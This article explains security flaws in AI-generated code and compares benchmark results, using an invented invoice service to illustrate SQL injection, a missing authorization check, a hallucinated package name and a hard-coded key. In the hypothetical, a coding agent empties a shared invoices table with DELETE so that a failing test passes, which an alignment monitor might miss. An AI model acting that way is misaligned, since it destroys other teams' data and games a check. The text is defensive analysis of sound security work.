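# Security checks on code written by language models, and how they differ from controls on agent actions

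## Generated code, its flaws and the places where it can be checked

Generated code is code written by a language model, whether the model finishes a programmer's line, writes a whole file or changes several files in an existing project. Like code written by people, it can do everything the user asked for and still let a stranger read or destroy data. Two kinds of safeguard address this risk. An output check examines the code for flaws, before or after it joins the product. An action control permits, blocks, confines or records an operation that an agent performs through its tools. Some products combine the two. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of safeguards that Meta uses in production, including CodeShield, which scans the code an agent writes, and AlignmentCheck, which compares the agent's actions with what the user asked for.

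The agents discussed here are coding agents, which are language models that run in a loop with tools for reading and editing files, running commands and testing their work. The model produces only text. That text can include a tool call, which is a request for one action outside the model, such as running a command or writing a file. An ordinary program around the model carries out the request and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The loop ends when the model stops calling tools or reaches a limit. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) allowed each agent up to 500 turns with no person involved, and the agent could build, run and test the project as often as it needed within that limit.

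In what programmers call vibe coding, the user states what the software should do and often checks only whether the result works. The agent decides the rest, including how to treat untrusted input and who may see what. A functional test, which checks that the program does what the user requested, will not expose bad decisions about these matters. Wu and colleagues give the example of a document importer that handles ordinary archives correctly but lets a specially crafted archive write files outside the importer's directory. Finding that flaw requires a security test, which attacks the running program to see whether the attack works. The strongest of the six agents they tested passed both kinds of test on only 25.1% of tasks.

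### From request to release

A change starts as a request from a developer, often only a sentence or two long. The agent reads the existing files, edits its own copy of them, installs the packages it needs and runs tests. Its code can already be checked while it works. In a scenario that Chennabasappa and colleagues describe, an agent copies an unsafe database query from a popular web post, CodeShield scans the edit and rejects it, and the agent rewrites the query until the scan passes. Speed matters because the agent waits for every verdict, and CodeShield's first pass takes about 60 milliseconds.

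When the edits are ready, the agent commits them, which means that version-control software such as Git stores them as a separate step in the project's history. The history keeps every step, so if one commit adds a password and the next removes it, anyone who can read the repository (the project's files and their history) can still find the password. The commit goes to a server, where an automated build compiles the program, installs the packages it depends on and runs the tests. Slower checks, including attacks on a running copy of the program, fit well at this stage.

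A colleague or another model then reviews the diff, the list of lines the change adds and removes, and either approves it or asks for corrections. After approval, somebody merges the change into the main version of the program, and a release puts that version on the servers customers use. Scanning can continue after the release, but by then any flaw is open to attack.

Only the diff follows this path. By the time the commit exists, the commands the agent ran while working have already taken effect on the developer's machine or on anything that machine could reach.

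### Bugs, weaknesses and vulnerabilities

A bug is any behaviour of a program that its makers did not intend. Many bugs, such as a misaligned column on an invoice, are useless to an attacker. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make the program do what its owner forbids. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, keeps a numbered catalogue of kinds of weakness called the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). Its *CWE Glossary* defines a weakness as a condition that could, under certain circumstances, contribute to a vulnerability. A CWE number therefore identifies a kind of mistake, and an instance of that mistake need not be exploitable. For example, if a program assembles a query unsafely but uses only text that no outsider controls, the code has a weakness that an attacker cannot exploit.

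A CVE number (for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a separate programme) identifies one public vulnerability. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), an authorised organisation, often the product's own supplier, should assign a number when it has reasonable evidence of the vulnerability and somebody has disclosed it or is about to. Vulnerabilities in products that were never publicly available should not get one. Flaws that reviewers catch before release and flaws in a company's internal tools therefore normally have no CVE number, so CVE counts are a poor guide to how often models write vulnerable code.

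The same rules describe a vulnerability as something that allows the violation of "an explicit or implicit security policy". MITRE notes that a product's policy is generally implicit in its code or in its programmers' assumptions. Local flaws are visible in the code itself, while policy flaws are visible only to someone who knows a rule the code does not state, such as who may see which record. MITRE warns that automatic analysis may have trouble with issues that depend on business rules, since the program produces no clear error when it breaks one.

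### Precision and recall

Suppose a program contains 20 flaws. A check reports 15 places in the code, and 12 of them are real flaws. Its precision, the share of its reports that are real flaws, is 12/15, or 80%. Its recall, the share of the program's flaws that it reports, is 12/20, or 60%. When precision is low, developers waste time on false reports and learn to ignore the check. Low recall leaves flaws in the product. Recall is harder to measure than precision because it requires a list of all the flaws, including those the check missed.

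Chennabasappa and colleagues report that CodeShield had a precision of 96% and a recall of 79% on a hand-labelled sample of 50 generated completions per programming language. It therefore missed roughly one in five insecure completions, which is hard to reconcile with their remark about the database scenario that "unsafe code never lands". Its precision would be lower on code with fewer flaws, even if it raised false alarms at the same rate, because those alarms would make up a larger share of its reports.

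### The invoice service

Take an invented case. A company runs an invoice service, and a developer asks a coding agent for an endpoint (an address on the server that a browser can call) where a logged-in customer can search and download invoices. The agent writes two functions in Python, which in shortened form look like this:

```python
import pdfinvoicekit

STORAGE_KEY = "EXAMPLE-9f2c41d7"

@app.get("/invoices")
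@login_required
def search():
    sql = ("SELECT id, total FROM invoices WHERE customer_id = "
           + str(current_user.id)
           + " AND reference = '" + request.args["q"] + "'")
    return jsonify(db.execute(sql).fetchall())

@app.get("/invoices/<int:invoice_id>/pdf")
@login_required
def download(invoice_id):
    row = db.execute("SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE id = ?",
                     (invoice_id,)).fetchone()
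    pdf = pdfinvoicekit.render(row)
    storage.save(pdf, key=STORAGE_KEY)
    return pdf
```

The code has four flaws, although it passes its functional tests. Those tests log in as a customer, find an invoice by its reference and download it. The line `@login_required` blocks anyone who has not logged in.

**SQL injection.** The search function joins whatever the customer types into a query in SQL, the language in which programs address databases. The customer's text sits between two quotation marks. If the text itself contains a quotation mark, the value ends early and the database reads the rest as part of the command. An attacker with customer number 7 who searches for `x' OR 'a'='a` produces this condition:

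```sql
WHERE customer_id = 7 AND reference = 'x' OR 'a'='a'
```

The database evaluates AND before OR, and `'a'='a'` is always true, so every row matches and the attacker receives every customer's invoice list. MITRE's *CWE-89* describes an almost identical attack. It also describes a worse one, possible where the database accepts several statements at once, in which the attacker appends a command that deletes the table's contents. The remedy is a parameterized query, which keeps the customer's text separate from the command so that the database never treats the text as SQL. Stripping out quotation marks is a poor substitute because legitimate names such as O'Reilly can contain them.

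**The missing ownership check.** The download function uses a parameterized query, which blocks SQL injection. But it fetches whichever invoice number appears in the address, so a customer who has opened invoice 1041 can change the number to 1042 and read someone else's invoice. The function checks who the user is (authentication) but not whether that user may see the invoice (authorization). MITRE's *CWE-639* uses nearly the same example, an invoice lookup that is safe from SQL injection but still displays any invoice on request, so a developer can fix either flaw without fixing the other.

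This is a policy flaw. The search function filters by customer, which suggests the rule, but nothing in the code confirms it, and an accounts clerk might properly read every invoice. It is not entirely clear how well tools find such flaws. MITRE rates static analysis, which examines code without running it, as highly effective against this weakness, but says only that it "can find some instances".

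Programs borrow much of their code from packages, which an installer fetches by name from a public registry. The model made up the package name `pdfinvoicekit`. If nobody had registered that name, the installation would have failed and exposed the mistake immediately. But public registries generally let people publish under any free name. Suppose an attacker guessed that models would invent this one and published a package under it that produces PDFs but also runs the attacker's commands. The tests would then pass, and the import line would look normal to a reader who didn't look up the package. The usual vocabulary also fits this case badly. The CVE Program excludes general-purpose malicious code from its definition of a vulnerability, although it allows the label for a product that somebody has modified to become malicious.

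`STORAGE_KEY`, the password the service uses to save PDFs at a storage provider, is written in the source code, so anyone who can read the code has it. MITRE's *CWE-798* covers such hard-coded credentials. This is the "outbound" variant, in which a program contains the password for another system. The key will remain in the repository's history even if the line is deleted, so the company has to cancel it and issue a new one. Keys belong outside the code, for instance in a secrets manager, a service that supplies them to the program when it runs. Moving the key to a configuration file helps less than it seems to, because somebody may commit that file too, as MITRE points out.

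While the agent was working, one of its tests failed. The test adds a single invoice and expects to find exactly one in the table, but it ran against a database that other teams also use, so the table also held their rows. The agent issued a tool call that ran `DELETE FROM invoices`, which emptied the table, and the test passed on the next attempt.

That command left the two functions exactly as they would have been without it, so even a reviewer who knew every CWE would find no trace of it in the diff. The loss shows in the database, and in a log of tool calls if somebody keeps one. An attacker might delete the same rows through the SQL injection, but an output check can flag the line of code responsible before release. Only an action control could have stopped the command, because it was an operation rather than a flaw in the code. The two kinds of safeguard are independent of each other.

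Not every action control would have done so. Chennabasappa and colleagues designed AlignmentCheck to detect when an agent has drifted from its user's goal. This agent was still pursuing that goal when it emptied the table, so AlignmentCheck might well have allowed the command. The database would have rejected it if the agent's account had lacked permission to delete rows.

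## How often generated code is vulnerable

Published rates of vulnerable generated code vary widely. In one test from 2026, the best coding agent wrote working and secure code for a quarter of its tasks. In another test, the best model passed 68% of the security tasks. An audit of live applications found vulnerabilities in 91%. These figures measure different things, and much of the variation comes from what researchers asked the models to write and how they graded the code.

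### The Last Secure Code Benchmark

Wu and colleagues built the Last Secure Code Benchmark from 150 real vulnerabilities. Of these, 115 came from public CVE records, and five security experts took the other 35, all in Java, from their own companies' code. The researchers ranked the public candidates by the number of files the repair changed, the number of lines it changed and the size of the project. They then averaged the three rankings and selected the hardest candidates in each language, so the results describe deliberately difficult cases.

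Each vulnerability became three tasks, for a total of 450. A function task removes the functions that the repair changed (median 94 lines), a file task removes whole files (median 480 lines), and a repository task removes a larger part of the project (median 2,480 lines). The agent has to write the missing code so that it works with the rest of the project, which stays in place.

The specification for each task describes what the code must do without mentioning security. A specification can require the flaw if it describes the vulnerable program, or give away the fix if it describes the repaired one. To avoid both problems, a model without access to the repair wrote the drafts, and a review agent with access to it rewrote any clause that required the flaw or hinted at the fix. The experts then checked every clause.

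Hidden functional and security tests check the code. Many of the tests that came with the public cases only searched the source text for certain words, so an agent could sometimes pass by adding a comment. The experts replaced the public cases' tests with ones that attack the running program. The researchers also pasted each repair into the vulnerable code as comments and dropped every task where that version passed the security tests. A pass means only that the known attacks fail, and the new code may have other flaws that the tests do not cover.

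Each of six agents attempted every task once, without internet access. The last column below counts a vulnerability only if the agent's code worked and was secure at all three sizes.

| Model | Working (%) | Working and secure (%) | Working and secure at all three sizes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 91.1 | 25.1 | 12.0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol (OpenAI) | 89.1 | 24.7 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | 89.3 | 22.0 | 8.0 |
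| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | 87.1 | 21.3 | 7.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (DeepSeek) | 73.6 | 18.0 | 6.7 |
| Kimi-K3 (Moonshot AI) | 91.3 | 16.4 | 2.0 |

Claude Fable 5 produced working code for 410 tasks, but 297 of those programs were open to attack. It leads GPT-5.6-Sol by only two tasks, so the order at the top means little. Kimi-K3 has the highest functional rate but the lowest functional-and-secure rate, so functional scores alone are a poor basis for choosing a model. Some of the researchers work at Alibaba, whose model Qwen3.8-Max helped write the specifications and tests. Qwen3.8-Max ranked in the middle, so it doesn't seem to have benefited.

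The agents succeeded on rather different tasks. At least one of them wrote working and secure code for 198 tasks (44.0%), and none did for the other 252. All six succeeded on only 19. The 44.0% could be reached only in hindsight, since nobody could have known beforehand which agent to pick for each task.

As the task grew from a function to a repository, the functional-and-secure rate fell for three of the six models Wu and colleagues tested, although they write that it stays flat or rises for every model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell the furthest, from 22.7% to 16.0%, while GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 20.0% to 30.7% and Claude Fable 5 from 22.0% to 26.7%. Much of the fall came from code that no longer worked. On the 52 vulnerabilities for which every agent produced working code at all three task sizes, DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell only from 26.9% to 25.0%, while GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 23.1% to 42.3%. So writing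 more code does not by itself make the result less secure. A possible reason, which Wu and colleagues offer tentatively, is that when the agent has only a small gap to fill, the surrounding code leads it to reproduce the original flaw.

### Local flaws and policy flaws

The benchmark covers 24 CWEs, which Wu and colleagues group into eight families by what the defence has to do. The rates here combine results from all six agents.

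| Family | Vulnerabilities | Working (%) | Working and secure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | 24 | 77.5 | 34.3 |
| Path and file handling | 24 | 89.4 | 24.3 |
| Injection | 40 | 86.4 | 23.9 |
| Deserialization (turning stored data back into objects) | 7 | 96.8 | 19.0 |
| Access control | 24 | 91.7 | 18.3 |
| Input validation and limits | 16 | 85.4 | 14.6 |
| Server-side request forgery (making a server fetch what it should not) | 7 | 89.7 | 2.4 |
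| Information exposure | 8 | 88.2 | 0.7 |

The problems at the top and bottom of the table differ in where a programmer would have to look to notice them. A memory-safety flaw is usually local. In one task, the agents worked on libheif, a library that reads image files, and had to write code that follows references from one image to another. If a file contains no references, code that doesn't check for this reads past the end of an empty list. Five of the six agents handled the empty list, but GPT-5.6-Sol's code took the first entry without checking and crashed on every malformed file. The check takes one line, and anyone who reads the loop can see that it is needed.

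Information exposure is usually a policy flaw. Another task came from syft, a tool that lists the components of a piece of software. The agents had to write a nine-line structure that holds a key and its password. Syft includes its settings in reports that users publish, and all six agents marked the password for printing with everything else, as the neighbouring structures do. Marking the field to be left out is no harder, but to see that this is needed, the agent has to recognise that the password is a secret and work out who will read the report.

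The same thing happened with LocalAI, a program that serves AI models. Users can give the server an address from which to fetch a list of models, and an address that starts with `file://` makes the server read its own disk. The fix limits these reads to the models directory. None of the agents added that restriction, so an outsider could read files such as the server's list of user accounts.

These tasks are arguably unfair, because the tests check for rules that nobody gave the agents. A programmer with the same specification could have asked about them, but the agents had nobody to ask. Some of the rules are fairly obvious, however, such as keeping strangers from reading a server's account files. The near-zero rates show that agents rarely infer such rules, but not how well they would follow written ones.

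The division into local and policy flaws explains the two ends of the table better than the middle. The benchmark covers two of the invoice service's four flaws, SQL injection (a local flaw) and the missing ownership check (a policy flaw), but not the hard-coded key or the made-up package. The pooled functional-and-secure rates for the two covered weaknesses are nearly the same, at 19.4% and 19.8%. For code injection, in which a program runs an outsider's text as code, the agents' rate was only 4.9%, even though the flaw is often plain to see in the source. Models can therefore write a local flaw most of the time, but a check that reads only the code seems to have a chance of finding it.

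### A one-sentence reminder

Wu and colleagues also tested whether asking for secure code helps. They reran four of the agents on all 450 tasks, adding a sentence to each task that asked for code that was "secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities". The functional-and-secure rate rose from 24.7% to 46.2% for GPT-5.6-Sol, from 21.3% to 38.2% for GLM-5.3, and from 22.0% to 37.6% for Qwen3.8-Max. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained 1.1 percentage points, or five tasks, which could be luck because each agent attempted each task once. Functional rates changed by no more than 3.2 points in either direction, so the agents produced working code about as often as before.

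GPT-5.6-Sol could write secure code for roughly another fifth of the tasks but did so only when asked, which means a good part of the original failure was not due to ignorance. Wu and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to a lack of secure-coding knowledge. This may explain local flaws, but it fits policy flaws less well. The three agents that responded to the reminder reached about 50% on deserialization, path handling and memory safety, while their scores on information exposure and server-side request forgery stayed near the bottom. A general request to be secure does not supply the missing rule about who may read the report or which files the server may open.

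The sentence is worth adding because it takes little effort, but even the best of these agents failed more than half the tasks with it.

### Change from one release to the next

To test whether generated code is becoming less vulnerable, *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) followed seven model families through three releases each, 32 models in all. It used CWEval, an existing set of 119 short tasks in five programming languages. Each task asks for a single function without mentioning security, and comes with both a functional and a security test. Every model answered each task 100 times, producing 380,800 programs in total.

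Their main measure is the gap between the share of answers that work and the share that both work and withstand the attack. If 90 of a task's 100 answers work and 60 of those are also secure, the gap for that task is 0.30. This describes a user who accepts the first answer. The researchers also estimated whether a model can find a secure solution at all, by working out the chance that 50 answers include at least one that is working and secure. If *b* of the 100 answers qualify, the chance is

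1 − C(100 − *b*, 50) / C(100, 50),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. One good answer in the hundred gives a chance of 50%, and five give 97%.

The table shows how the single-answer gap of each family's main model changed, in percentage points, compared with the first of the three releases. A minus sign means the gap narrowed, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

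| Family | Second release | Newest release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | −20.5* | −17.5* |
| DeepSeek | −1.1 | −9.4* |
| MiniMax | +1.0 | −5.6* |
| Qwen | +0.5 | −5.0* |
| Z.ai | −1.4 | −4.6* |
| Moonshot | +0.5 | −3.7* |
| Google | −6.5* | −2.7 |

No model family closed the gap between the share of answers that worked and the share that were both working and secure. Among the newest main models, the gap ranges from 13 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The gap alone can mislead because it can barely change while the code gets considerably better. Between Google's first and newest releases, the share of working answers rose from 69% to 94%, and the share of working and secure answers rose by about as much. By subtraction, roughly two thirds of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers were both working and secure. In every family, the newest main model produced more working and secure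 answers than the first.

But progress was uneven. When the researchers allowed 50 answers, the second releases from Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot had significantly wider gaps than the first, which suggests that the newer models had lost the ability to solve some tasks securely. GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's cheaper model, was less secure than its predecessor GPT-5 mini on most of the 16 weaknesses that caused the most trouble overall. A company that switches to a newer model should therefore repeat its security tests.

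An earlier study by Cannavale and colleagues found no significant narrowing of the gap in Llama, the only model family it covered that anyone can download and run. Santos de Moura and colleagues tested five other such families and found that the gap narrowed in all five, so Llama seems to have been unrepresentative.

Two weaknesses, log injection and HTTP response splitting, barely improved in any model family. In log injection, a program writes an outsider's text to its log without removing line breaks, which lets the outsider forge entries. HTTP response splitting is a similar mistake with the headers that a web server sends. Both flaws are local and can be fixed in one step, but nearly every model makes them nearly every time. Results for cross-site scripting, in which a page displays a user's text so that it runs as a script in other people's browsers, varied by family. OpenAI's newest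 main model avoided it in all its working answers, while Qwen's models almost never did. Several weaknesses were tested with only one or two tasks, so these results may reflect the tasks as much as the weaknesses. CWEval is also older than most of the models, and if its tasks were in their training data, the newer releases will look better than they should.

GPT-5.6 Sol was tested in both this study and the Last Secure Code Benchmark. It wrote working but insecure code in 13% of its CWEval answers and in 64% of its attempts on the benchmark. Both tests leave security out of the request and grade by attacking the running code, but their cases differ greatly. According to Wu and colleagues, a CWEval answer averages 10 lines, while the benchmark's function tasks average 155 and come from a pool of deliberately hard vulnerabilities. Difficulty probably matters more than length, because GPT-5.6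 Sol did even worse on the benchmark's function tasks (74% working but insecure) than on its much longer repository tasks. The comparison is imperfect because the model ran as an agent on the benchmark and answered directly on CWEval.

### Veracode's averages

The security company Veracode has tested more than 100 models over four years. ITPro's *Researchers tested over 100 leading AI models on coding tasks* describes each task as a piece of code that a model can complete correctly in several ways, at least one of which contains a known weakness. In Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report*, models passed 56% of the security tasks on average, compared with 55% in its first report, and the best model, GPT-5.5, passed 68%. The latest round covered 11 new models and 80 tasks, and six of those models scored between 50% and 53%.

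Veracode sells code scanning, so it gains when customers worry about generated code. Its announcement does not explain how it graded the answers, but it presumably used its own scanner. That matters because scanners can miss weaknesses and raise false alarms. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite an experiment on code from GitHub Copilot in which the static tool CodeQL found the weakness that each task targeted in 18% of samples, while people found it in 74%. Code that does nothing useful can also pass a test of security alone, so the other studies test security and functionality together.

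The 56% also averages two very different groups of results. Models passed 83% of tasks on SQL injection and 87% on cryptographic algorithms, but only 15% on cross-site scripting and 12% on log injection. Hardly any kind of flaw has a pass rate near the average, and a different mix of tasks would have produced a different overall figure. Veracode also gives averages of 51% for models specialised in coding and 52% for general-purpose models. If every model belongs to one of those groups, the overall average has to lie between 51% and 52%, so the 56% must come from a different set of models or a different weighting.

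On SQL injection, the models Veracode tested passed 83% of tasks, while the agents in Wu and colleagues' benchmark produced working and secure code in 19.4% of attempts. On cross-site scripting, the benchmark's rate was higher, at 31.5% against Veracode's 15%. How hard either weakness is to avoid depends on the task. A short query with an obvious place for the user's text is easy to write safely, but one assembled piece by piece across several files may not be. So a rate for SQL injection is a rate for the particular tasks chosen to test it.

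This may also explain why Veracode's average stays flat while Santos de Moura and colleagues find improvement in every model family. Veracode's set of models changes between reports, and the average over a changing set can stay flat even if each family improves.

### Whole applications

An agent that builds a whole application decides how the program handles users, pages and databases, whereas a model that fills in one function works within decisions someone else has already made. Theori, a security company, examined 28 agent-built applications with Xint, its automated tool for finding and testing vulnerabilities. Xint's *The Top Security Vulnerabilities Generated by AI Code* reports that its researchers expected many injection flaws, but injection "barely showed up". That looks incompatible with Veracode's finding that models fail 85% of cross-site scripting tasks.

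Of the 28 applications, 27 were small ones that five models from Anthropic and OpenAI built from scratch, some from a careful specification for a link-shortening service and others from a casual request for a message board. The other was Gnuboard7, a large system for running websites, which AI had rewritten from older code to make it more secure. Xint confirmed 434 flaws, and SecurityWeek's *Vibe-Coded Apps Riddled With Exploitable Security Flaws* reports that 196 were in the small applications and 238 in Gnuboard7. There were 44 injection flaws. Subtracting the classes in Xint's chart puts 41 of those in Gnuboard7, where they made up 17% of the flaws, and only 3 in the small applications.

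The choice of models also explains some of the conflict with Veracode. Theori used only models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and OpenAI's newest main model never failed CWEval's cross-site scripting tasks when its code worked. Veracode averages over models from many developers, and some of those models may fail nearly every time. Veracode's percentage also covers only tasks where the model had an opportunity to write the flaw, whereas Theori counted flaws in finished programs without recording how many opportunities there had been. An agent can avoid most of those opportunities by picking a framework that makes displayed text safe by default.

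Theori's numbers also have weaknesses. Xint graded the applications with its own product, so the count omits any flaw the tool can't find. Xint describes the 434 flaws as verified by proof of concept, but says elsewhere that it did not run them as live exploits. One large application is too few to show that size was the cause, especially since Gnuboard7, unlike the others, grew out of old code.

Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) audited a larger sample, drawn from real applications, in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*. They searched the code-hosting site GitHub for traces of two popular tools, Anthropic's Claude Code and the app-building service Lovable. They kept projects in which AI had made the first commit and at least 90% of both the commits and the lines of code. That left 9,041 applications, of which 984 were web applications open to the public. The audit covered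 a random 200 of those 984.

Two agents, each working with two different sets of security instructions, examined every application and produced 11,150 reports. Removing duplicates left 2,125 candidates. Another agent discarded those with no workable attack, and then two of the researchers independently checked the rest against the source code and the live website. They counted only the 1,186 vulnerabilities that both judged exploitable. To estimate what the process missed, outside researchers audited 20 applications without seeing the results, and they found nothing new. On Juice Shop, a web application with a list of known flaws, the process found 95.7% of them.

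Of the 200 applications, 182 (91%) had at least one vulnerability, and the median among those was six. Deng and colleagues rated about two thirds of the vulnerabilities high or critical. Broken access control, the category that includes the invoice service's missing ownership check, affected 64% of the applications, and injection affected 54%.

So injection is not rare in applications that agents build and people use. Theori's applications may have escaped it partly because they were small. In Deng and colleagues' sample, applications of up to 5,000 lines averaged 2.1 vulnerabilities and those above 20,000 lines averaged 12.4, although the number per thousand lines fell from 0.85 to 0.22. Real projects also go through many rounds of changes, and some of their code may come from older models than the ones Theori used. The evidence does not show how much each of these factors matters. Theori's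 result seems to hold for small, new programs written by recent models from two developers, and it would be unwise to generalize beyond them.

The two studies agree better on flaws that depend on knowledge from outside the code. Authorization flaws made up 11% of Theori's findings in the small applications and 28% in Gnuboard7. The most common class in the small applications was resource exhaustion (71 of 196), where nothing stops a visitor from overloading the server. Andrew Wesie, Theori's chief technology officer, said in Help Net Security's *The AI code vulnerabilities that grow with your app* that preventing this requires understanding the system's limits, such as how many requests per second it should expect. That number often isn't in the code. Hard-coded or default secrets, like the invoice service's storage key, were the largest group of critical flaws in the small applications (11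 of 23). These flaws are local and easy to spot, but the program runs normally with them.

### Running the same request again

To test how often an agent would repeat a mistake, Deng and colleagues took 70 vulnerabilities from their study, returned each project to its state before the flaw, and asked an agent for the same feature again. With a short, non-expert request, GPT-5.6-Terra reintroduced the vulnerability in 25.7% of runs. The figure is low partly because they chose tasks on which an agent had already failed, and a fresh attempt at such a task tends to go better even if nothing has improved.

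Further runs each changed one thing. Asking for production-ready code cut the rate to 11.0%, and giving the agent security instructions cut it to 11.9%. Asking the agent to review its own changes made little difference (23.8%). A long prompt full of technical detail raised the rate to 45.7%, apparently because the agent followed the details literally and used less judgment. The stronger model GPT-5.6-Sol did no better than GPT-5.6-Terra. As in the reminder experiment, a few words about the standard of work prevented many flaws but not all of them, and these results suggest that the words need not mention security.

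Results also varied by chance. Deng and colleagues ran every combination of vulnerability and setting three times, and in 22% of the combinations the flaw came back in some runs but not others. One secure answer is therefore weak evidence that a model will handle the same request securely again, and small differences between models tested once per task deserve little weight.

### The missing comparison with human code

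None of these rates shows whether people would have done better, or how much of all generated code is vulnerable. Every benchmark task gives the model a chance to make a known mistake, which much ordinary code does not. A model that succeeds on 25% of these hard cases could still write a far higher share of harmless functions in a typical project.

The Last Secure Code Benchmark can't use the original programmers' results as a human baseline, because Wu and colleagues selected programs that had turned out to be vulnerable. The original programmers therefore failed all 450 tasks, but this doesn't show that programmers always fail or that agents do better.

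Deng and colleagues present their rates beside those of OWASP, a non-profit that publishes a list of the ten main security risks in web applications. OWASP reports injection in about 3% of applications, compared with 54% in Deng and colleagues' sample. They rightly warn that the two figures are not directly comparable. Four rounds of auditing by agents, with people confirming the results, may find far more vulnerabilities in any application than the methods behind OWASP's figures. Measuring how much of the difference comes from AI would require the same audit of applications that people wrote.

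Xint acknowledges that its study had no human baseline either. It does cite CodeRabbit, a company that sells automated code review, which found that proposed changes written with AI contain 1.7 times as many issues as human ones. These issues aren't necessarily security flaws. Developers also choose which work to give a model, so the two groups of changes may have involved different kinds of work.

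Santos de Moura and colleagues cite a study that comes closer, in which developers who used an AI assistant wrote less secure code and felt more confident about its security. Because the study looked at people working with help, its findings may not carry over to agents that write whole programs alone. A direct test would give professional programmers the same benchmark specifications, which don't mention security, and run the same hidden tests on their code.

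## Why models write vulnerable code

Flaws in generated code can come from the request, from other code the agent reads while it works, or from someone who causes them deliberately. Experiments support all three explanations, but for deliberate flaws they show only what an attacker could achieve, not how often attackers try.

### Requests that leave security out

The developer of the invoice service never told the agent that customers must not see each other's invoices. Such omissions seem normal. In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) watched 14 professional developers use Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on small tasks whose descriptions did not mention security. All 14 left security out of their first prompt, although another passage of the paper puts the number at 12. They had all just discussed security in an interview, which should have made them more likely to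 mention it.

In one session, the model wrote an endpoint for updating user profiles that took the user's identity from the request, so anyone could edit anyone's profile. This is much the same mistake as the invoice service's missing ownership check. The developer spotted the flaw at once, and another developer found further problems by asking the model whether any remained. The other 12 developers did not look for security problems or were satisfied with code that had them. The group is too small for reliable percentages. One participant also said he would not have accepted the same result at work.

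Ordinary development does little to correct missing security requirements. Deng and colleagues point out that when an agent invents something that doesn't exist, the program often breaks, so somebody fixes it. Leaving out a security requirement usually has no visible effect. They also describe an agent that exported backup files and left it to the user to keep them out of the repository, which a user may not know to do.

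An agent can thoroughly check everything the request mentions and still write vulnerable code. Wu and colleagues describe how Kimi-K3 rebuilt a service that imports archives. The specification required the service to read each file as YAML, a format for structured data, but left the method to the agent. Kimi-K3 used the library's default loader, which allows a file to determine what kinds of object the program creates. It wrote 27 checks of its own, found and fixed a bug with damaged archives, and expanded the set to 33 checks. The code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol worked from the same specification but chose the library's safe loader, and their code passed all the tests.

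Kimi-K3 may have lacked knowledge of the safe loader, or it may not have inferred that the task needed it. In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, Farinha (2026) calls the first a capability failure and the second a specification failure. If specification failures are common, stating the requirements should help without any change to the model. He tested this by giving Claude models added security requirements. A program selected these from his own security manual, using only each task's text. On 59 short Python tasks, the share of answers that passed every security test rose from 44.1% to 78.0%. On log injection, which nearly every model in the study by Santos de Moura and colleagues got wrong nearly every time, the answers went from passing none of nine tests to passing all nine. Nine tests is a small sample, but at least this model could avoid the flaw when given the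 requirement.

The share of answers that were both working and secure rose much less, from 20.3% to 30.5%, and the increase could be due to chance (p = 0.109). Farinha also ran 28 larger tasks, each a complete web backend, and tested the results with real attacks. Among the programs that worked, the share that withstood the attacks rose from 65% to 86%, but the number that both worked and withstood them rose only from 17 to 18. Fewer programs worked, mostly because the new code was stricter than the functional tests allowed for. For example, one program required passwords of eight characters, while the test used `pass1`. Farinha blames the tests, which is partly fair, but a program that rejects more input will also tend to pass more security tests. Of the six backends that worked without the requirements but failed with them, two failed because of coding errors.

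The study's only author tested his own manual, with one attempt per task. But its security results agree with those of the larger reminder experiment by Wu and colleagues, so the lack of any mention of security in the request probably explains a good part of the flaws.

### Copying from nearby code

A coding agent reads parts of a project before adding to it, and is usually right to follow the existing code. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents also copy that code's security flaws. The ETH Zurich researchers gave agents the same task several times and changed only how secure similar code was elsewhere in the project.

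The researchers' 96 backend tasks consist of 24 small web services, each in four programming frameworks. The agent writes a new service in a project that already contains zero to five finished services. These do unrelated jobs, so the agent doesn't need to read them. The researchers built a secure and an insecure version of each finished service and confirmed that both worked. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 attempted every task three times in each setting, and the researchers graded the results with hidden functional tests and attacks.

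The 20 pairs of C/C++ tasks come from five real open-source projects, among them the video library FFmpeg. The researchers cut out the code around a known memory-safety flaw and asked the agent to write the missing code. Similar code elsewhere in the project is secure in one task of each pair and insecure in the other. The researchers tested Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on these tasks in addition to the three other agents, and each agent made five attempts per task.

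The table gives the average change in the share of secure, working answers, in percentage points. For the C/C++ tasks, "working" means only that the project compiled.

| Comparison | 96 backend tasks | 20 pairs of C/C++ tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure related code against none | −3.4 | not tested |
| Secure related code against none | +4.4 | not tested |
| Insecure related code against secure | −7.8 | −35.4 |

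The two main figures, 3.4 and 35.4, therefore measure different things. The C/C++ tasks have no neutral version because an agent can't fill a gap in a C program without the code around it. The 35.4 points therefore combine the harm from bad examples with the help from good ones. The backend figure that combines both effects is 7.8 points. Sun and colleagues suggest that the C/C++ effect is still larger because the agent has to rely on existing code in those tasks.

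GPT-5.6 Sol changed the most. Its secure share on the C/C++ tasks was 91% with secure code nearby and 42% with insecure code nearby. In OpenSC, a set of tools for smart cards, the agent read a neighbouring file that did nearly the same job as the missing code. The agent's code checked the length of its data when that file did, but left the check out when the researchers removed it from the file, and the known attack then worked.

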